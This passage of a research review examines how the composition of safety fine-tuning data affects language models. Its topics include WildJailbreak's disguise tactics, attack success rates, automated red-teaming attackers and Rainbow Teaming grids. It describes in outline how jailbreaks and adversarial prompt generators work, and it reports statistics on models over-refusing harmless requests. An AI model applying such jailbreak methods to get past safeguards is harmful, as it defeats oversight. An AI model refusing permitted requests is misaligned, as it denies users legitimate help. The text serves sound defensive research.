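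- **Quality:** 1,000 examples with middling scores from the STAR-1 pipeline gave 83.9%, compared with 93.3% for the high-scoring ones.
- **Reasoning:** removing the reasoning from the 1,000 high-scoring examples reduced the average to 79.2%.

Stricter filtering therefore helped more than using forty times as much data. Diversity is the first of the dataset's three design principles, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. That would require a second set of 1,000 high-scoring examples from only one or two categories. Wang and colleagues also found over-refusal, which they reduced by adding up to 915 contrastive benign examples. Across two models, the share of harmless borderline prompts that got an answer rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the rate of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

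The clearest test of variety addresses a different problem, which arises when companies let customers fine-tune a model. Harmful examples in the customers' data can undo the model's safety training. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by mixing harmful examples into mathematics problems. To protect the model, it used a set of safety examples 3% the size of the fine-tuning data. After each ordinary training step, the method checks how well the model still reproduces the safe responses. If the error exceeds a threshold, the method adjusts the model to bring it back down.

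To choose the safety examples, they gave each a relevance score *q*, its highest similarity to anything in the fine-tuning data. The weight of a possible pair, with similarity *s* between the two examples, is

(*q*₁ × *q*₂)⁸ × (1 − *s*²)

and a similar formula extends this to larger sets. Two near-copies with relevance 0.95 and similarity 0.95 get a weight of 0.043. Two examples with relevance 0.90 and similarity 0.5 get 0.139, so the method prefers the slightly less relevant but more varied pair.

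After training on random safety examples, Qwen 2.5 7B, an instruction-tuned model with safety training, had an average attack success rate of 15.9%. Training on the most relevant examples did no better, at 16.5%, because many of them were nearly identical. Choosing examples for both relevance and variety gave a rate of 9.5%. All three sets had the same size and training method, so these results are good evidence that the mix of examples matters.

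The advantage of variety disappeared when Chen and colleagues mixed the safety examples into ordinary fine-tuning without the corrective step. The harmful data overwhelmed the safety examples, and attack success was 74.6% with the most relevant examples and 74.9% with the relevant and varied ones. The test was also mild because its prompts came from the same four datasets as the safety examples.

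### Restoring refusals or teaching them

Small sets may work so well because they only bring out refusal behaviour the model has already learned. If so, their success is weak evidence of how many examples it takes to teach safe behaviour in the first place.

The strongest evidence for this objection is in *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has safety training, on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 95.5%. They then trained the damaged model for ten passes on a single example, a short refusal of a general request to get around security measures, and attack success fell to 0%. The same treatment reduced attack success from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen 2.5 and from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral.

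One short refusal can't describe every kind of harm in the test, so the model must already have contained that information. After repair, the models also ranked in the same order as before the damage, when Llama was the safest, followed by Qwen at 12.1% and Mistral at 23.6%. Even a refusal on a narrow topic had broad effects in an older Llama model, where refusing a single malware request cut overall attack success from 95.2% to 16.4%.

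Timing also seems to matter. *Safety at One Shot* added a single refusal example after the harmful training, with no harmful data mixed in. The SPARD experiments used far more safety examples, chosen at random, but mixed them into the harmful data during ordinary fine-tuning, and attack success fell only from 87.9% to 73.6%.

The objection doesn't apply equally to all the studies, because their models started from different places:

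| Starting point | Study and model | Safety examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate safety training | Pham and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 500, random | Harm score 2.37 → 0.64 |
| No deliberate safety training | Menezes and colleagues, Manacá 1.7B | 1,539 refusals | Refusals of harmful requests about 1–3% → 97.2% |
| Partly safe already | Wang and colleagues, 7B reasoning model | 1,000 | Safe responses 45.4% → 93.3% |
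| Safety-trained, then damaged | Zhang, He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | Attack success 95.5% → 0% |
| Safety-trained, harmful data in fine-tuning | Chen and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | 3% of fine-tuning data | Attack success 87.9% → 9.5% |

Pham and colleagues (first row) describe their aim as preserving safety during fine-tuning, but their main model appears to be the plain version of Llama 2, not the safety-trained chat version. If so, their main results are about teaching refusal, despite the paper's title.

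The Portuguese model is the best counterexample to the objection, because it apparently had little refusal to bring out and supervised fine-tuning had to teach it. After training on 291,223 general examples, it refused almost none of 218 harmful requests. After safety training it refused 97.2%, and a manual check found only one harmful response. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless prompts. The developers had first tried preference training three times without success. In one attempt, the model learned to rate refusals above harmful answers almost perfectly on the training pairs, yet it refused none of the 16 test requests when it wrote its own responses.

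Teaching refusal also seems to take more examples than restoring it. Fifty random examples hardly affected Llama 2, while one was enough to restore refusal in Llama 3.1. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the 50 examples were mixed with 20,000 others. An appendix experiment by Pham and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it used the same safety data to train Llama 3 models with and without prior instruction and safety training. Increasing the random examples from 50 to 100 reduced the harm score by 14% in the model without prior training, from 2.09 to 1.80, and by 35% in the model with it, from 1.28 to 0.83. This is consistent with restoring refusal taking fewer examples. But a Mistral model listed without an "Instruct" label improved as much as the Llama model with prior training, so prior safety training may not be the only reason for the difference.

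Small sets can also make a safety-trained model safer than it originally was. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on their 1,000 examples with the reasoning removed, and its rate of safe responses to jailbreaks rose from 73.2% to 99.6%. Reminding the model of its earlier safety training would not obviously raise the rate above its original level. Making the model more cautious in general would, but they tested two of the reasoning models for over-refusal, not this one.

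The two groups of models are not sharply separated either. Bianchi and colleagues tested Guanaco, which was trained on public conversations with no special safety data. It gave 24 unsafe responses out of 50, compared with 44 for their LLaMA model, probably because some of the conversations contained refusals. Models trained on other models' output can learn to refuse in the same way, and such output is now common in pretraining data too.

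A model that has never refused a request may still be able to recognize many harms. For example, the LLaMA model disagreed with hateful claims, though it would argue for them on request. A few hundred examples would then only need to teach such a model to refuse what it can already recognize as harmful, which would explain why a small set covers so many unseen requests. This may also explain the results of experiments in which researchers had models unlearn their answers to just 100 harmful instructions. If this explanation is right, small sets should fail on harms that the model does not recognize, or in formats where it does not connect harm with refusing, as happened when Bianchi and colleagues trained on questions and tested on instructions.

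## Changing the composition of a large synthetic corpus

If a few hundred safety examples work by connecting refusal to harms a model already recognizes, they should work less well on disguised requests. Testing this requires a dataset with enough direct requests and jailbreaks that researchers can leave out either kind and still have tens of thousands of examples. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang et al., 2024) introduced such a dataset, WildJailbreak. The models trained on it in that paper are obsolete, but researchers still use the dataset for training and testing in 2026.

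### From chat logs to 262,000 examples

Jiang and colleagues took their tactics for disguising harmful requests from prompts written by real users. From two public collections of chatbot conversations, they kept about 16,850 flagged prompts that drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from the tactics in every prompt and defined any tactic not yet on the list. It found 105,438 instances of tactics, which fell into the 5,688 clusters mentioned earlier.

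The safety datasets of the time contained few of these tactics. In 500 prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, the same analysis found 66 clusters and about two tactics per prompt, compared with about six per prompt in the chat logs.

To make new jailbreaks, GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral rewrote direct harmful requests, each time using two to seven tactics from the 500 most common clusters. Filters discarded rewrites that had lost the original request or become harmless. The finished dataset has four types of example:

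| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Jailbreak-style | 82,728 | 78,706 |

Each harmful jailbreak has the same refusal as the direct request it came from, so the model is trained to answer the request the same way with or without the disguise. The benign half consists of contrastive examples. The direct ones use alarming words innocently or are harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The jailbreak-style ones wrap such requests in the same tactics as the harmful jailbreaks, such as an elaborate role play. As in the bookshop's third training set, the surface feature alone no longer shows whether to refuse.

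### Leaving out one type at a time

The researchers fine-tuned the base Llama 2 7B model on 300,000 general examples and up to 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type. They first removed refusals from the general data because some of them refused and then complied anyway.

They tested direct requests with 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They also made their own jailbreaks by disguising HarmBench requests with the same generator and the same 500 clusters of tactics, and kept 2,000 that had worked on at least one of several weaker models. None of the underlying requests appeared in training. An outside test used 300 prompts that put HarmBench requests into "Do Anything Now" templates people had written and shared online. The last test used 250 harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

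| WildJailbreak data added | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, own jailbreaks | Attack success, "Do Anything Now" | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Direct only, harmful and benign | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style only, harmful and benign | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
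| Harmful only, direct and jailbreak | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

The model trained only on direct examples refused almost every openly stated HarmBench request but complied with more than half of the similar requests that the generator had disguised. The topics were much the same, so the disguise must explain most of the failures, as the partial-concept account predicts.

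More surprisingly, training on jailbreak-style examples alone left an attack success rate of 20.8% on direct requests. A jailbreak is a harmful request in disguise, so a model that had learned to find the request inside it should also have refused the same request made directly. The model probably based some of its refusals on how long and elaborate the prompt was.

Leaving out a type also makes the training set smaller, which could explain some of these differences. A second experiment controls for size by comparing sets of 60,000 examples, each mixed with 150,000 general ones. Attack success on the dataset's own jailbreaks was 57.0% after training on direct requests alone and 2.3% after training on all four types. On direct requests, it was 15.7% after training on jailbreaks alone and 2.5% after training on all four. The types of example therefore mattered far more than the total number.

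Protection spread across topics. WildJailbreak's published list of harm categories doesn't include hacking or chemical and biological weapons, although its category for illegal activities could cover some of both. Training on the full mix lowered attack success from 76.9% to 17.3% on HarmBench's cybercrime requests and from 54.8% to 0% on its requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Attack success on copyright requests fell only from 33.8% to 20.0%, even though copyright violations have their own category in the training data.

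The responses mattered as well as the prompts. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model on three existing public safety datasets, its attack success rate on direct requests was 66.0%, worse than the 59.1% without any safety data. They suspected the preference data in two of these datasets. Supervised fine-tuning on a response that is merely better than its alternative may teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

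*WildGuard* reports a similar experiment on guard models, in which each source of data helped most on tests that resembled it. Removing adversarial examples lowered F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, by more than 8.4 points on adversarial prompts. Removing real user conversations lowered it by 10.3 points on a benchmark made from such conversations.

### What the benign examples contribute

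Besides preventing over-refusal, the harmless examples made the model more resistant to jailbreaks from outside the dataset. Training on harmful jailbreaks alone gave an attack success rate of 1.0% on the dataset's own jailbreaks but 44.3% on the "Do Anything Now" prompts. Adding harmless jailbreak-style examples lowered the "Do Anything Now" rate to 16.0%, even though none of them demonstrated a refusal. When the training set also had direct examples, adding the harmless half lowered that rate from 36.7% to 14.0%.

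The likely reason is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to refuse anything written in the generator's style. The over-refusal rates fit this explanation. The model trained this way refused 54.8% of harmless prompts in that style but only 7.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, slightly fewer than the model without safety data. Refusing based on the generator's style doesn't help against templates that people wrote in a different style. When half of the training prompts in the generator's style are harmless, the model has to consider what each prompt asks for, and that skill can carry over to other styles of jailbreak.

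There are several reasons to doubt that the model had learned a better boundary between harmful and harmless requests. One is that adding the benign examples doubled the amount of safety data, but the extra data is not a good explanation. In the second experiment, 10,000 jailbreak-style examples, half of them harmless, brought the outside rate down to 26.3%, well below 44.3%, with only about a tenth as many harmful jailbreaks, though the amount of general data also differed.

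A more serious problem is that a second outside test, JailbreakTrigger, showed no such gain. It uses simple templates from 13 categories of attack. The model trained on jailbreak-style data refused 80.0% of the prompts when its training set included the benign examples and 80.5% when it didn't. When the training set also included direct examples, adding the benign half raised refusals from 81.8% to 86.8%. The test counts refusals rather than harmful responses, so safe answers that aren't refusals don't raise the score. Even so, a model with a much better boundary should probably have gained more.

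Jiang and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests inside "Do Anything Now" templates, so the fall to 16.0% could partly be because the model learned to refuse every request in those templates.

The benign examples may have left other shortcuts in place. The phrase "how can I" appears 7,466 times in the direct benign prompts and at most 415 times in the same number of direct harmful ones, which are more often phrased as commands. A model could use such differences to tell benign prompts from harmful ones without judging harm, and test prompts from the same generator might contain them too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contrastive benign examples removed one shortcut, but weaker evidence that the model learned a concept of harm instead.

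The gap between 1.7% on the dataset's own jailbreaks and 14.0% on the outside ones may overstate the effect of an unfamiliar disguise. If the outside test drew on all of HarmBench, including copyright requests, the templates did not cause some of the failures, because the model complied with 9.1% of the full collection even when the requests were direct. On the other hand, the outside test may not have been entirely new to the model, since some users in the chat logs had probably tried the same popular templates. Training on material from the "Do Anything Now" collection itself worked less well than training on WildJailbreak, with a rate of 27.3%. That model had learned little about refusing in general and complied with 53.5% of direct requests.

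### The same contrast in newer models

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, repeated part of the comparison on two Llama 3 models that already had safety training. They also studied adversarial difficulty, which they measured separately for each model. They sampled 64 of the model's responses to each of 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and three judges voted on whether each response was harmful. They kept the prompts that drew both harmful and safe responses, and counted a prompt as harder the more harmful responses it drew. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2,388 prompts qualified. They trained it on either the hardest half or a random half of these, using the model's own safe responses as targets. In some runs they added an equal number of contrastive benign examples.

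| Training data for Llama 3 8B Instruct | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-like prompts | Average share handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 83% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 57% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 59% |
| Hardest, with benign examples | 5.1% | 49.0% | 73% |
| Random, with benign examples | 7.9% | 30.0% | 81% |

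The last column averages the share of jailbreaks the model resisted and the share of harmless prompts it answered. By that measure, all four training sets made the model worse. Harder examples reduced attack success, but when the training set included benign examples, they raised over-refusal by much more. The harder examples seem to have made the model more cautious rather than better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

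Over-refusal after harmful-only training therefore occurs in newer models too, and contrastive benign examples still reduce it. However, Gupta and colleagues didn't find that these examples also lower attack success on jailbreaks from another dataset. Adding benign examples to training data made up of the hardest jailbreaks raised attack success on adversarial prompts from WildGuard's data from 0.3% to 2.9%. The "Do Anything Now" result still lacks a clear replication, although the 0.3% starting rate left almost no room for improvement on this test.

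Over-refusal was also much worse than in the 2024 study. When Jiang and colleagues mixed just 2,000 examples, half of them benign, into 150,000 general instructions and trained a model with no earlier safety training, it refused 8.8% of harmless jailbreak-like prompts. Gupta and colleagues trained on roughly 2,400 examples with no general data, and their model already refused 22.4% of such prompts. The rest of the training mix and the model's earlier training may matter as much as the ratio of harmful to benign examples.

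### How many examples are enough

*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that robust safety takes tens of thousands of examples, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a few hundred safety examples are enough. The paper increased the WildJailbreak data from 2,000 to 60,000 examples, split equally among the four types, while keeping 150,000 general examples fixed.

| WildJailbreak examples | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, own jailbreaks | Attack success, "Do Anything Now" | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-like prompts |
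|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.7% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% | 3.6% |
| 40,000 | 4.4% | 4.5% | 12.3% | 2.4% |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

The two findings agree for direct requests. The smallest mix, with only about 500 direct harmful requests and 500 harmful jailbreaks, removed nine-tenths of the failures. Training on 2,000 direct examples, half of them harmful, did about as well, at 7.5%.

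The disagreement is about jailbreaks, where the kind of example matters more than the number. Increasing direct-only data from 2,000 to 60,000 examples lowered the success rate of the dataset's own jailbreaks only from 64.0% to 57.0%. Five hundred harmful jailbreaks, as part of the smallest mix, lowered it far more than 30,000 direct harmful requests did.

Pham and colleagues had more success with mostly direct safety data. The attack success rate on disguised requests was 7.1% after training on 1,000 examples. However, they used different attacks, and the WildJailbreak test includes only prompts that had already worked on some model.

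The model trained on the smallest mix also handled new combinations of tactics well. If the generator chose tactics evenly, 500 jailbreaks would use each of the 500 clusters between four and five times but include fewer than 4% of the possible pairs. The test prompts combined up to five tactics, so most of the combinations were new, but attack success still fell from 72.5% to 9.5%. This fits the theoretical result of Abedsoltan and colleagues, in which a learner has to see every component but not every combination. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the model learned something about the style of the generator that produced all the prompts.

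More data mainly helped with the remaining failures. Going from 2,000 to 60,000 examples cut attack success on the dataset's own jailbreaks to about a quarter of its earlier level, and on the outside jailbreaks to about two-fifths. Success on the outside jailbreaks stopped falling after 40,000 examples and was still 14.0% in the main experiment, which used 200,000 examples and twice as much general data. By then, new tactics would probably have helped more than additional combinations of the same 500.

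Jiang and colleagues concluded that it takes up to 60,000 examples for more than 95% of responses to be satisfactory, meaning safe for harmful requests and helpful for harmless ones. But the number depends on the test. On the dataset's own jailbreaks and their harmless counterparts, the average rate passed 95% with 10,000 examples. A developer concerned mainly with direct requests could stop much earlier, but one who expects new kinds of jailbreak may never reach 95% with this data alone.

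Fine-tuning on up to 100 jailbreaks left a weakly safety-trained model far from robust, even when the jailbreaks were chosen for variety. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas et al., 2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on 50 to 100 jailbreaks from a pool of 1,494, along with ordinary instructions. Many attacks with different wording produced similar internal activity in the model, so the researchers picked examples that were far apart in that activity. The model explicitly refused 461 of WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful test prompts after training on 100 random examples, and 498 after training on 100 chosen ones. That is only about a quarter of the prompts, though some of the other responses may have been harmless. Choosing examples this way helped only slightly, since 80 chosen examples and 90 random ones both led to 437 refusals.

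### Later use of the dataset

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, included 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts in its supervised fine-tuning set of 939,344. Together with prompts from WildGuard's data and a third dataset about when not to comply, they made up about 12% of the set. Removing all three from the training of an 8-billion-parameter model lowered its average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills roughly unchanged. This supports the earlier finding that safety data does little harm to general ability, but it doesn't isolate WildJailbreak's contribution. Removing a different dataset, 100,000 real user conversations, raised the safety score to 95.2, so general data can affect safety as well.

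*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same safety data leaves the same gaps in different models. The study applied the recipe, including WildJailbreak, to small models from 75 pretraining runs and measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreaks. Two copies of one pretrained model, given the same safety data in a different order, had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

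In only 27% of such pairs of models, the most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against the other. Corrective examples collected from one model's failures may therefore miss some of the next model's failures. This variation between models is also a reason not to read much into small differences in the 2024 experiments, such as 14.0% versus 16.0%, because those results appear to come from single training runs.

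Training after supervised fine-tuning can undo some of its safety gains. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer family of open models whose reasoning version goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured the safety of the 7-billion-parameter models after each stage. For the ordinary chat version, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark from 35.4% to 4.8%. Preference training raised it again, and the final model's rate was 9.8%.

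The data may be part of the reason. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that some examples in Olmo 3's post-training data teach compliance with unsafe requests, and that safety got worse during preference training. These contradictory examples resemble the ones that Jiang and colleagues removed from their general data.

Researchers have also become more careful about using WildJailbreak as a test. *ReSI* (2026) trains on the dataset, labels its test prompts "in-distribution", and uses separate outside tests for challenging and adaptive attacks. WildJailbreak may not be an independent test even for a model trained on a different dataset. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) points out that WildGuard's data and WildJailbreak draw on the same collection of chat logs, so a detector trained on one may have already learned the other's style. To check for this, the paper tested its detector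 on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared few phrases with WildGuard's training data and used attack strategies missing from it. The detector did only modestly worse on these prompts.

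## Training on varied attacks found by automated search, then attacking again

The tactics in WildJailbreak came from prompts that users had already tried. Developers can also search for a model's failures directly through automated red teaming, in which a second model, the attacker, writes prompts until some of them draw harmful responses. Pairing the successful prompts with safe responses gives corrective data that is difficult at least for the model under attack, because each prompt has already made it respond harmfully. The data may not be varied, though, because an attacker that finds one weakness can keep exploiting it instead of finding others.

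### Why attackers repeat themselves

Attackers usually learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward each time the target responds harmfully. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an attacker against GPT-4 Turbo on little more than this reward (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*). It succeeded 96% of the time, but its attacks were nearly all alike. They measured this by turning each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average distance between embeddings was 0.02, compared with 0.24 for an untrained attacker that succeeded only 1% of the time.

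The mathematics of the reward explains the repetition. Suppose one prompt works 90% of the time and another 80%, and the attacker is equally likely to write either before training. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, here of strength *λ*, the best possible attacker writes the two prompts in the ratio

e^(0.1/*λ*) to 1

If *λ* is 0.01, that is about 22,000 to 1. The second prompt works almost as well as the first, but it practically disappears.

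Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in training where attacks start to become less varied. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and training scored each attack against the average for its request. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, whether the success is a new idea or a near-copy of an old one. The attacker also gains by copying, since attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than those that most resembled an earlier failure.

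Another possible explanation is that the attacks narrow because the target learns to refuse all the others. Tava tested this by training one attacker against a target that kept learning and another against a target that never changed. It measured the spread of each attacker's prompts as the average distance between attacks on the same request. After 12 updates, the prompts kept 89.1% of their original spread against the learning target, but only 49.6% against the fixed one. A learning target therefore seems to delay the narrowing rather than cause it, although Tava ran each condition only once.

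Repetitive attacks also reveal little about other models. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained several attackers against a small version of Google's Gemma. The attacker rewarded mainly for success succeeded in 98.5% of attempts against that model, but in none against nine of ten others. Adding a bonus for novelty made the prompts varied, but none of them succeeded.

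Their alternative was a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. In the simplest case, the two prompts in the example above would appear in the ratio 9 to 8. The balance between success and variety was hard to set, and this attacker succeeded only 11.6% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore saved the successful prompts it had found and trained a new attacker to imitate all of them equally. The new attacker succeeded on 85.2% of attempts against Gemma and on 23% to 77% against the other ten models.

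### A grid of attacks

Quality-diversity search keeps attacks varied through the way it stores them. The best-known example for language models is *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which stores attacks in an archive, a grid with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the strongest prompt found so far for one combination, such as fraud with role play. A prompt is compared only with others in its own cell, so a very strong attack does not displace weaker ones elsewhere.

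At each step, a language model takes a prompt from the archive and rewrites it for a different cell, usually one where the archive is still weak. The target responds to the new prompt, and a judge compares this response with the target's response to the cell's current prompt. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful response stays in the cell. After 2,000 steps against Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 judged 92% of the prompts in the archive successful.

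A full grid covers fewer kinds of attack than it appears to. Samvelyan and colleagues chose the categories in advance, so a style of attack that nobody listed has no cell. The labels also record what the rewriting model was instructed to produce, and no classifier checks whether it did. The categories overlap too, so the same prompt could fill many cells. To prevent that, the method discards rewrites that are too similar to the original. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the grid filled largely with versions of the same attacks, and a measure of shared wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1.

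The difficulty of an archive depends on the model it was built against. Prompts found by attacking Mistral 7B worked on that model 96% of the time but on Llama 2-chat only 1% of the time. Prompts found by attacking Llama 2-chat worked on Mistral 64% of the time. A developer who collects attacks on a weaker model may get examples that a stronger model already refuses.

### One round of training

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attacks against Llama 2-chat 7B, with 1,500 prompts in total. They paired the 1,200 prompts from 12 archives with refusals, fine-tuned the model on these pairs and kept the other three archives for testing.

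| Test | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR, a different automated attack | 14% | 0% |
| New search against the trained model | 92% | 39% |

The held-out archives were the easiest test. Their prompts came from the same generator and grid as the training prompts, so the model had trained on 12 prompts for every combination of risk and style in the test. The search had also chosen the test prompts for their effect on the model before this training. Only about one of the 300 still worked afterward.

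PAIR is a different method, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt for one specific request, but it was a weak attack on this model even before training. The 14% seems to come from 14 successful prompts, which covered 11 of 100 harmful requests. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, counted those successes, while a classifier designed for this set of requests counted only one before training. A fall to zero from so few successes is little evidence of protection against new methods in general.

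In the third test, the attacker could adapt. It searched the same grid for another 2,000 steps, this time keeping whatever worked on the trained model. Such a search can succeed often even if single attempts rarely do. If a model fails on a share *p* of new attempts and the attacker makes *k* independent attempts at each cell, the expected share of cells with a successful attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

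With *p* at 2.5% and *k* at 20, this is about 40%. The real search also built on its own successes, so its attempts were not independent. The 0.3% and 39% figures are therefore compatible, since 0.3% is the chance that an old attack still works and 39% is the share of cells in which a persistent attacker can find a new one.

Giving the original model an old set of safety instructions from Meta achieved some of the same improvement without fine-tuning. With the instructions, a search succeeded on 51% of the grid, compared with 39% after fine-tuning. Meta had dropped those instructions because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The fine-tuned model may have become overcautious too, since its training data, like that of the most overcautious WildJailbreak models, had no contrastive benign examples. Its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness hardly changed,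 but none of these tests includes harmless requests that look like attacks.

It is also unclear how much the variety of the archives contributed, because Samvelyan and colleagues did not train a second model on 1,200 less varied prompts. Llama 2-chat already had safety training, and training on a single refusal has restored much of that behaviour in models that had lost it. Training on 1,200 refusals from a few cells of the grid might therefore have worked nearly as well on the held-out archives. It would be more interesting to compare the two models on the repeated attack, which gave the 39% figure, since an adaptive attacker would look for whatever the narrower data had missed.

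Later Llama models remained vulnerable to the same search. Meta used Rainbow Teaming to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3, according to Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024). When the researchers ran the search against Llama 3 8B, about 92% of the prompts in the finished archives succeeded as attacks, the same as for Llama 2-chat.

### Varied and repetitive data compared

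Lee and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They generated 1,024 prompts with each of six attackers, wrote refusals with the target model itself, and trained six copies of Gemma, one on each set. They then tested every copy on the prompts from every attacker. The sets were the same size but differed in both variety and difficulty:

| Attacker that wrote the training prompts | Success against Gemma before training | Variety of prompts |
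|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for success | 98.5% | Almost none |
| Rewarded for success and novelty | 0% | High |
| Imitated existing harmful prompts | 3.9% | High |
| Saw a few harmful prompts as examples | 18.3% | High |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | High |
| GFlowNet, then imitation of its successes | 85.2% | High |

The copy trained on the last set best resisted the attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods. This was an easy test because one of those attackers wrote nearly the same prompt every time, another had never succeeded against Gemma, and the third was the first stage of the researchers' own method.

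None of the other five copies could defend against prompts from the last attacker. One had trained on very effective prompts with almost no variety, and the other four on varied prompts that mostly didn't work. Neither difficulty nor variety seems to have been enough alone. But the only copy that did well had trained on other prompts from the same attacker, so it didn't have to generalize far. A fairer test would train copies on two equally effective sets of prompts, one varied and one not, then attack them with prompts from a different source.

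In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) varied the model's responses instead of the prompts. A safety-trained model that nearly always refuses a request may still comply once in a few hundred attempts. To find these rare failures, they generated 1,024 short partial responses to each request, kept a small group that differed most in meaning, extended those, and repeated the process until they had 64 complete responses. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with the harmful responses as negative examples and refusals as positive ones. For comparison, they also trained on harmful responses from ordinary random sampling and from diverse beam search, which builds several responses in parallel and penalizes shared words.

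| Source of the harmful responses | Requests with at least one harmful response | Average distance between harmful responses | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search | 88% | 0.24 | 41% |
| Ordinary sampling | 75% | 0.31 | 36% |
| Selection for variety | 97% | 0.47 | 24% |

Without this training, attack success was 75%. An attack counted as successful if any of 64 sampled responses was harmful. If every request were equally likely to produce a harmful response, a 75% success rate would mean that 2.1% of individual responses were harmful. A 36% rate would mean 0.7%, and a 24% rate would mean 0.4%.

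Selection for variety also found harmful responses to more requests, so the model trained on those responses probably saw more examples. But diverse beam search also found harmful responses to more requests than ordinary sampling did, and training on its responses, which were the least varied, helped least. This suggests that the number of examples isn't the whole explanation. The middle two columns of the table describe Qwen 2.5 7B on one benchmark, which appears to be the setting of the training experiment because the starting rate of 75% is the same.

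This experiment provides some of the better evidence that variety matters, but the variety is in how the model complies with requests rather than in how the requests are made. In describing it, Hajra and colleagues mention neither held-out requests nor a test for over-refusal. If the test requests were also in the training set, the results would show only how thoroughly the model unlearned its answers to them.

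### How researchers measure variety

These comparisons depend on how variety is measured, and researchers have not agreed on a measure. The oldest measures count shared words. Embedding distance is more flexible because it can detect paraphrases, but it doesn't separate the subject of a request from the tactic. In the bookshop, one customer might ask for the ending of a romance as a limerick and another for the ending of a thriller as a limerick. These requests could score as varied on both measures because they concern different books and share few words, even though they use the same trick.

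Beutel and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared attackers. An attacker rewarded for novelty looked more diverse than one without that reward, but the researchers found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". To try to separate style from subject, they estimated which directions in the embeddings represented the attackers' goals, removed them, and measured the distances that remained.

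| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for success and novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Rewarded for differing from its own earlier attacks | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Rewarded for differing from them in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last two attackers rank in opposite orders on the two measures, but the differences may be partly chance because results varied between training runs. Both attackers received a specific goal for each attack, drawn from a varied list. They achieved that goal only about 3% of the time, although OpenAI's moderation classifier counted most of their attacks as successful. They had learned to elicit some kind of harmful response, largely regardless of the goal, and the failures they found were less varied than the goals.

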